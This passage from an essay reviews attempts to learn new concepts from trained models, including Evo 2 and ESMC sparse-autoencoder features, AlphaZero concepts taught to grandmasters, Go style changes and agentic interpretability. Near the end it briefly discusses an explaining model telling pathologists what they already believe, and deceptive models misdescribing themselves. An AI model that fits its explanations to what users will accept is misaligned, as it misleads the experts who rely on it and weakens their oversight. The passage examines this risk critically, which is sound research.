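Evo 2 was trained without labels linking spacers to phages, so the feature seemed to reflect a connection learned from DNA alone. It could also have reflected memorised phage sequences that matched the spacers in the array. To test this, Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers so that they matched no phage, and the feature was still active. They concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with phage DNA and had not simply memorised the sequences.

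The control rules out simple memorisation, but it also shows that the feature does not detect where a spacer came from, because the feature was active on scrambled spacers generated by a computer. It was also active on the DNA after the array's last repeat, which is not a spacer. Evo 2 reads DNA in one direction and predicts the next letter, so the feature may represent something like "a repeat has just ended, so foreign DNA probably comes next". Learning this from raw sequence would be impressive, but a biologist could not use the feature to decide whether a particular spacer came from a phage or from somewhere else, such as a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that bacteria exchange).

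Scrambling the spacers cannot show whether the feature responds specifically to CRISPR arrays or to any sequence that repeats at regular intervals. One could test this by keeping the spacers and replacing every copy of the CRISPR repeat with the same unrelated sequence of equal length. If the feature stayed active, regular repetition would be enough to explain its activity.

Whatever the feature represents, biologists have known about the link between spacers and phages since 2005. The feature is most likely to lead to something new in regions that geNomad, a program for finding viral DNA, had not marked as viral. Some of these regions contained genes that often accompany prophages, such as those for integrases, the enzymes that insert viral DNA into a genome, so they may be prophages that geNomad missed. But this evidence is again a match to known genes. A laboratory would have to confirm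 it, for example by showing that the region can still produce virus particles, though that test would miss prophages that have decayed too far to produce them.

The feature is also less reliable than its best examples suggest. *LAMBDA* compared it with a neural network classifier built on Evo 2 and trained to find prophages. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feature scored 0.636 on average and the classifier 0.680. This is a respectable result for a feature that nobody trained on labelled prophages, but it means that Evo 2 contains information about prophages that the feature does not capture.

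Arc Institute's *Evo 2* update, which accompanied publication in *Nature*, reports successful laboratory tests of the model's designs. Of 285 phage genomes designed by a fine-tuned version, 16 produced viruses that multiplied and killed the intended bacteria. Researchers also built DNA designed to be open in some places and closed in others, and measurements in mouse cells matched the design with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95. These experiments show that Evo 2 has learned a lot about how genomes work, but none of them tested an SAE feature. In February 2025, Goodfire reported only early signs that researchers could steer Evo 2's designs through its features. No unlabelled Evo 2 feature appears to have led to a confirmed new fact.

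### Protein features and their labels

InterPLM, Simon and Zou's atlas of the protein model ESM-2, has come slightly closer. Its Nudix feature revealed information that was missing from Swiss-Prot but already known. To go further, researchers would need to take a protein that no database lists as having the Nudix motif, produce it in the laboratory and test whether it breaks down certain small molecules, as Nudix proteins do. They should also test some similar proteins on which the feature does not activate. Otherwise they could not tell whether the feature had picked out the working proteins or whether most proteins of that general shape would have passed the test.

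The largest atlas so far covers ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion parameters. Its feature activations are public for 6.8 billion proteins. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* describes how ESMC's developers used the language model GPT-5 to describe all 16,384 features. They assigned 2,984 features to binding sites for small molecules, for example, and 1,189 to the chemistry enzymes carry out. These descriptions are guesses, and GPT-5 can only describe a feature in terms biologists already use. If a feature corresponded to something new, GPT-5 would probably describe it as the nearest familiar thing.

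The study tested the features by using them to sort 4,868 microbial enzymes into 161 known classes. A simple classifier that knew only which features were most active in each protein was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 80.5% for BLASTp, a standard program that looks for the most similar known protein. Adding the strength of each feature raised the classifier's accuracy to 85.6%. Its main advantage was with the 123 test proteins for which BLASTp found no relative, where its top five guesses included the correct class 62.1% of the time.

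A harder test left a whole class of enzymes out of training, then used the features to predict which of seven broad groups its members belonged to. The predictions were right in 47.7% of cases, compared with 26.6% for a method based on short runs of amino acids and 14.3% for guessing. So the features carry chemical information beyond close family resemblance. The individual descriptions have weaker support. For hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules with water, the most informative feature had a convincing description of the atoms that do the splitting. But that feature alone supplied at most about 5% of the information needed to tell hydrolases from other enzymes. The feature may be accurate but rare, or its description may be only partly right.

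The study also reports 169,859 "dark" candidates, poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes. The researchers found these by keyword search, not by using SAE features. They looked for words that suggest an enzyme in the names of domains, known protein building blocks, already listed for these proteins in Pfam, another database. The study assigns only about 24,600 of the candidates to a type of enzyme, and nobody has tested any in the laboratory. Neither protein atlas seems to have produced a new fact from an unlabelled feature.

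### What the tested concepts have in common

The table compares these cases with the Alzheimer's marker and with Kendiukhov's single-cell atlas.

| Concept | New to people? | Independent data | Intervention outside the model | Replication by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanog motifs work best at multiples of 10.5 letters | Yes for Nanog, though known for some bacterial proteins | Held-out chromosomes | None that changed the distance | A similar period in *MEPP* |
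| Sox2 helps Nanog bind, but not the reverse | The direction was new | Held-out chromosomes | CRISPR edits in one region, as predicted | No direct repeat known |
| A chemical core that kills MRSA | Yes | 283 compounds tested | Bacteria in dishes and infected mice | No direct repeat known |
| Men's and women's retinas differ | Yes | Two further sets of photographs | None, and none needed for the claim | No direct repeat known |
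| Evo 2's phage feature | No | Other genomes, with mixed results | None | Partly, in *LAMBDA* |
| InterPLM's missing Nudix label | No, already in InterPro | A second database | None | Not applicable |
| ESMC's enzyme features | No | Held-out enzymes of known classes | None | No direct repeat known |
| DNA fragment lengths in Alzheimer's | Partly | 25 people | None | None |
| Gene features in single-cell models | No | Cells with one gene turned down | Same cells, with 3 of 48 factors matching | None |

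In the successful cases, the researchers turned the concept into something they could measure without the model, such as a distance in letters, a piece of a molecule or the length of a blood vessel. They could then test the claim whether or not the network represented that exact concept. Most atlas features have not been turned into measurements like these. They are described with phrases such as "catalytic triad geometry", and researchers usually test only whether the phrase fits more examples from a database.

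The successful teams also trained their models to predict a measured outcome: binding for BPNet, bacterial growth for the antibiotic networks, and sex for the retinal network. When attribution picked out a pattern, the team already knew what it was supposed to affect and which experiment to run. Evo 2 and ESMC, however, learned from unlabelled sequences. An unlabelled feature in one of these models might affect anything or nothing, so a biologist would not know which experiment to run first.

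None of the three teams used an SAE. This is only weak evidence against SAEs, because SAEs for biological models are only about two years old and a laboratory study can easily take that long. But SAEs also make it harder to choose which experiments to run. The retinal team had 14 hypotheses and could test every one, whereas the ESMC atlas has 16,384 features.

The new concepts were also close to existing knowledge. Biologists had seen proteins bind along one side of the helix in bacteria and their viruses, and had long suspected that helical spacing was part of the regulatory code. Vessel length is an ordinary measurement that nobody had thought to compare between the sexes. This familiarity made the concepts easy to state and test, but it also means these cases provide little evidence about whether researchers could confirm a concept unlike anything already known.

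We also can't tell from these published cases how often extraction succeeds, because a team that tests a concept and finds nothing has little reason to publish. Delavari and colleagues are the exception, since they reported all 14 of their hypotheses, including the nine that failed. Even with a narrow task, clear labels and human judgement in choosing what to test, only about a third of the ideas people took from the network held up.

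## How can people learn from a model whose answers they cannot recognise as right?

When ophthalmologists learned to tell men's retinas from women's, the patients' records showed whether their answers were right. People trying to learn a truly unfamiliar concept may have no such record. They also can't rely on whether the concept looks right, because they would be judging it by the knowledge it is supposed to extend.

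The fullest attempt to teach experts something they would not have recognised comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The study had a promising starting point because people and AlphaZero already share a lot of chess knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had found that probes could read many human concepts from the network, although the network was trained without human games.

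### From lines of play to a concept

To choose a move, AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores where those moves lead. The search ends with one preferred line of play and many inferior ones. If there is an idea behind the preferred line, something in the activations should separate it from the others. Schut and colleagues looked for that difference in four steps:

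1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings, so it would score about 61% against the weaker one. The ideas behind its choices probably came late in training.
2. For each position, they took the preferred line and several inferior lines that branched off from it at different moves. They skipped pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally.
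3. They looked for a concept vector *v*, a list of weights for the activations in one layer, such that *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every step. Here *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those along an inferior line. They also kept the sum of the weights' sizes as small as possible, which pushes most weights to zero and makes the vector sparse.
4. They searched for other positions in which the same vector separated the preferred line from an inferior one. These became puzzles for that concept, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

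The third step is easy to satisfy. The layers Schut and colleagues used have 16,384 activations each, and a line of play supplies few inequalities by comparison, so some vector will nearly always fit. Finding one is not evidence of a concept, so they put the candidate vectors through two filters before any grandmaster saw them.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an early training snapshot of AlphaZero, which had to agree with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. The student then trained on some of the puzzles and was tested on the rest. After fifty passes through a small set of puzzles, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

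But students trained on a concept's puzzles apparently also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The puzzles may therefore be more instructive in general, whether or not they share an idea. Training a student on equally hard puzzles drawn from many concepts would have been a stricter comparison.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran thousands of positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from *k* of these directions:

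novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this number was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

This score measures what happens in human games, which can differ from what people know. Grandmasters may understand a plan but avoid it because they can't calculate its consequences.

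### Four grandmasters, before and after

The four players were all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and no two players had the same concepts. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

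| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gave the fourth player's final score as 44%, which fits 7 of 16. The published table gives 7 of 15 but still lists the improvement as 6 percentage points.

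Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.024 for the pooled change. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from roughly 4 to 40 percentage points. Both figures assume that the puzzles are independent, but they aren't, because each player solved a dozen or more and several came from each concept. If we count players instead, all four improved, which would happen by chance one time in 16. If we count concepts, performance improved on 8 of the 13, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. A result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in 18.

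Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But their counts show eight gains and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, and that much variation requires a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, so the grandmasters probably did improve, but the evidence is modest.

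It is harder to say what the grandmasters learned. After studying a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero plays a quiet, strange-looking move, a grandmaster may simply start looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this priming could explain part of the improvement, though they expect top players to be less susceptible to it. A control group of grandmasters would have settled the matter, but the study only had a control for the machine students, in the form of copies trained on random positions.

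*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) has a suitable design for testing people. Learners studied two basic chess tactics using recommended moves with no explanation, a placebo that only looked like an explanation, or an explanation they could act on. In a grandmaster version, half the players could study AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions. Suppose priming alone would have raised the grandmasters' score from 25% to 36%, half the observed gain. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 36% from the observed 47%, the study would need about 310 puzzles in each group, or 26 players solving 12 each. There are too few world champions for that, so most of the players would have to be weaker.

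The scoring is another weakness, because a move counted as correct only if AlphaZero played it. In the preprint by Schut and colleagues, one grandmaster disputed a "correct" move. This scoring gives no credit for an equally good alternative, but it does give credit for imitating AlphaZero's style without understanding it. A different chess engine could have graded how much worse each chosen move was than the best one available.

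The published version reports counts instead of the preprint's percentages and calls the result a proof of concept. It covers the same four players and still has no control group.

### A missing concept or a missed calculation?

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. Several moves later White gives up the queen, and comes out ahead if the black pawn is on h6 but loses if it is still on its original square.

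Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, suggests that players often know the relevant concept but miss the move because they overlook something critical later in the line. On this view, the grandmasters lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate, which examples can't teach. Their improvement after training counts somewhat against this, since a few hours of study would hardly make a world champion calculate better, but the priming explanation also fits the improvement.

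A move that is right for AlphaZero can also be wrong for a person. Someone who plays the bishop to g5 and then overlooks the queen sacrifice may gain little from the detour. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) addresses this problem in an experiment with 20 club players, comparing advice that assumes perfect play afterwards with advice that accounts for how people are likely to continue.

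Schut and colleagues concede that it is not clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They roughly describe the concept as improving the placement of pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, and warn that this may not capture it fully. So the grandmasters may have learned something from the study, but it did not produce a statement that another player could read, test and reject.

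### What Go players picked up

Go players have learned from programs mostly without looking inside them. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its famous 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, when convention called for the third or fourth. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalls that onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. Players now regard such a move as reasonable. Silver also says that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner patterns that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some for patterns of its own, which professionals now study.

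Experts would have rejected move 37 if asked to judge it by eye. They accepted it after AlphaGo had won and they had seen many more games.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looked for a lasting change in professional games from 1980 to 2026. The researchers measured "strategic tension", which is high when many unsettled areas of the board depend on one another, so a single move can affect several at once. They added random stones to a position and used the Go program KataGo to estimate how the likely ownership of each area changed. Tension was stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled above its old level. Since 2016, professionals have been close to strong programs on this measure.

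The title claims more than the data can support. The rise in tension began eight years before AlphaGo's victory, when Go programs were far weaker than professionals. Cerioli and colleagues connect it with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but a trend with no comparison group could have other causes, such as changes in training or in who plays at the top. They rule out a general improvement in skill, because tension falls as amateurs get stronger. High tension is also not in itself a sign of good play, since random moves produce even more of it. The games therefore show that professional style came to resemble that of programs in one respect, but not which ideas the players learned.

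*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) has a comparison group, which the Go and chess studies lack. Participants worked on a task in which the best strategy was to accept losses on purpose. In 15 populations, the first generation of learners could watch machine players that had discovered this strategy, and later generations learned from earlier ones. In another 15 populations, people learned only from people. The populations that started with machine players earned more in the first generation and still did in the fourth, when the machines were no longer present. This is good evidence that people can learn a strategy from a machine, keep it and pass it on. However, people could state this strategy in a sentence, and the task gave them a score.

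### Why chess is the easy case

A chess program can play a position out thousands of times overnight, so people can easily find out whether a strange plan works. In mathematics, proof checkers play a similar role by verifying each step of a proof written in a formal language. A computer-checked proof is correct even if no mathematician can follow it. People may still have to work hard to understand why the theorem is true, but they know they won't waste that effort on a mistake.

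Biology has no similarly quick way to check a model's answers. If a tissue model suggests that disordered collagen leads to relapse within five years, researchers must either find suitable old samples or wait five years to check this. Testing the mechanism in cells or animals may also take months. Because these tests are slow, researchers may be tempted to ask an expert whether the concept makes sense instead.

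### What an expert's approval is worth

An expert's approval is evidence that a concept is true only if experts approve of true concepts more often than false ones. Suppose one candidate concept in ten is true, and experts approve of 90% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. Their approval then raises the chance that a concept is true from 10% to only 11%. For unfamiliar ideas, approval could even be evidence that a concept is false, because experts may reject a good but strange idea, like AlphaGo's move 37, and accept a false one that resembles something they already believe.

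Biologists can easily find false ideas plausible because almost any list of genes will support a story. Suppose a feature points to 50 random genes, and a biologist would be interested in any of 20 themes, such as inflammation or cell division, each covering 5% of all genes. A random list contains an average of 2.5 genes from a given theme and has about a 10% chance of containing five or more. If the themes are independent, 89% of random lists will include five or more genes from at least one theme. The biologist can then truthfully report that the feature picks out at least twice the expected number of inflammation genes, for example.

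A correction for multiple tests would remove most of these findings, but the biologist would have to list the 20 themes in advance, and people rarely know every explanation they would accept. The DNA-repair genes in Duke's cisplatin signature show how convincing such an explanation can be.

Experts can test how far to trust their own judgement. A colleague could mix real feature descriptions with descriptions of randomly chosen genes or image patches, hide which are which, and ask the experts to rate them all. If the random ones get nearly the same ratings, the experts' approval is weak evidence for the real ones. Their knowledge is still useful for tasks such as suggesting confounders and choosing which experiment to run.

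### Tests that don't need recognition

People can show that they have learned a concept by predicting new cases without the model. Suppose one group of pathologists studies slides that strongly activate the collagen feature, and a second group studies the same number of slides chosen at random. Both groups then predict relapse for patients at a third hospital, where every slide has the same dye, before the outcomes are known. If the first group predicts better, they have learned something real about relapse from the slides, even if they can't put it into words. The grandmaster study used part of this design, since the players finished by solving new puzzles without help.

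Teaching a second model is a cheaper test to run first. Researchers can train a small network on examples of the concept and see whether it learns more than it does from other examples. Schut and colleagues graded their student networks by agreement with AlphaZero, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero is so rarely wrong. For a tissue model, researchers would need to grade students on how well they predict actual relapses, because a student that learned the purple stain would score well on agreement with the model. The student should also differ from the original model, since a concept that only an earlier snapshot of the same network can learn may depend on how that network represents things.

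A claim about mechanism also needs a laboratory intervention, as in the staged test for extracted concepts. None of these tests requires anyone to find the concept plausible.

### Learning instead of deferring

Researchers hope to extend this work beyond chess and biomarkers. AI safety researchers call one such proposal "microscope AI", and it is associated with Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. People would train a model to predict some part of the world, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and then use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The model would never act or give advice. If this worked, people could benefit from a superhuman model without having to trust it, because they would check each piece of knowledge before using it. The fragment-length rule for Alzheimer's is a small example.

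A serious objection is that some knowledge may not compress into concepts that a person can hold in mind. A model's advantage might come from thousands of weak clues, none of which matters much alone, or from calculation, as the Lichess post suspects. Researchers can estimate how much of the advantage they have extracted:

share recovered = (rule − baseline) / (model − baseline)

In the earlier collagen example, the written rule raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.78. If the full model reached 0.90, the rule would recover a quarter of the possible gain (0.04 of 0.16). The rest could come from knowledge that nobody has stated or from unrecorded confounders, so the full model should first have to pass a test at a new hospital. If written rules still recover only a small share of the gain after many attempts, people must either defer to the model or do without most of its advantage.

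There is some evidence that human concepts are less useful for describing a network's later layers than its early ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues trained probes to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in an 18-layer chess network that plays at grandmaster level. The best probes were about 80% to 85% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. They conclude that the network's later representations are increasingly "alien".

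A less dramatic explanation of the result is that the last layers only have to judge the move, so they may discard information about the centre once earlier layers have used it. Failing to find a human concept with a probe does not show that an alien one has replaced it. The network is also no better than top players, and is much weaker at Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in random order. Still, Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero's later layers. If human concepts are hard to detect there too, people may have the fewest words for what they find in those layers.

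*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* is a position paper by Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, and four colleagues. It proposes that the model should help people learn from it. In agentic interpretability, a language model converses with a person, tracks what they know and misunderstand, and adapts its explanations. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a version of AlphaZero that can talk. If a player understood sacrifices but struggled with slow positional play, the model might introduce a new concept and set increasingly difficult puzzles. It would give the concept an invented name, such as "super_chess_37", to avoid forcing it into the nearest familiar word. The player could also ask why another move fails, which the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study could not do.

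A model can persuade people without being right. Suppose a language model is attached to the tissue model that relies on the purple stain, to explain its predictions. A pathologist asks why a patient is at high risk, and is satisfied when the answer mentions dark, crowded nuclei. If the system had a record of what this pathologist already believes, it could more easily produce an answer the pathologist would accept. Training it on users' satisfaction would reward such answers whether or not they were true.

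Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept that the method may be unsuitable for deceptive models, and recommend examining a model's internals directly when safety is at stake. They also suggest combining the two approaches by altering a model's internals while it explains what has changed, as surgeons talk to patients during brain operations. A false explanation would then have to fit changes that the researchers can see. This could reveal that an explanation misdescribes the model, but it would not detect the model's mistakes about the world if the explanation reported them accurately.

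They name evaluation as the main difficulty, because each conversation depends on the person. This makes the explanations hard to grade, but researchers can test the people who received them instead. They would first record the talking tissue model's predictions, such as which patients at the third hospital will relapse and whether restaining a slide will change their risk. The pathologists it has taught would then make their own predictions without the model. A control group should have equally long and friendly conversations with a model that gives placebo explanations, since these may leave people feeling that they have learned just as much.
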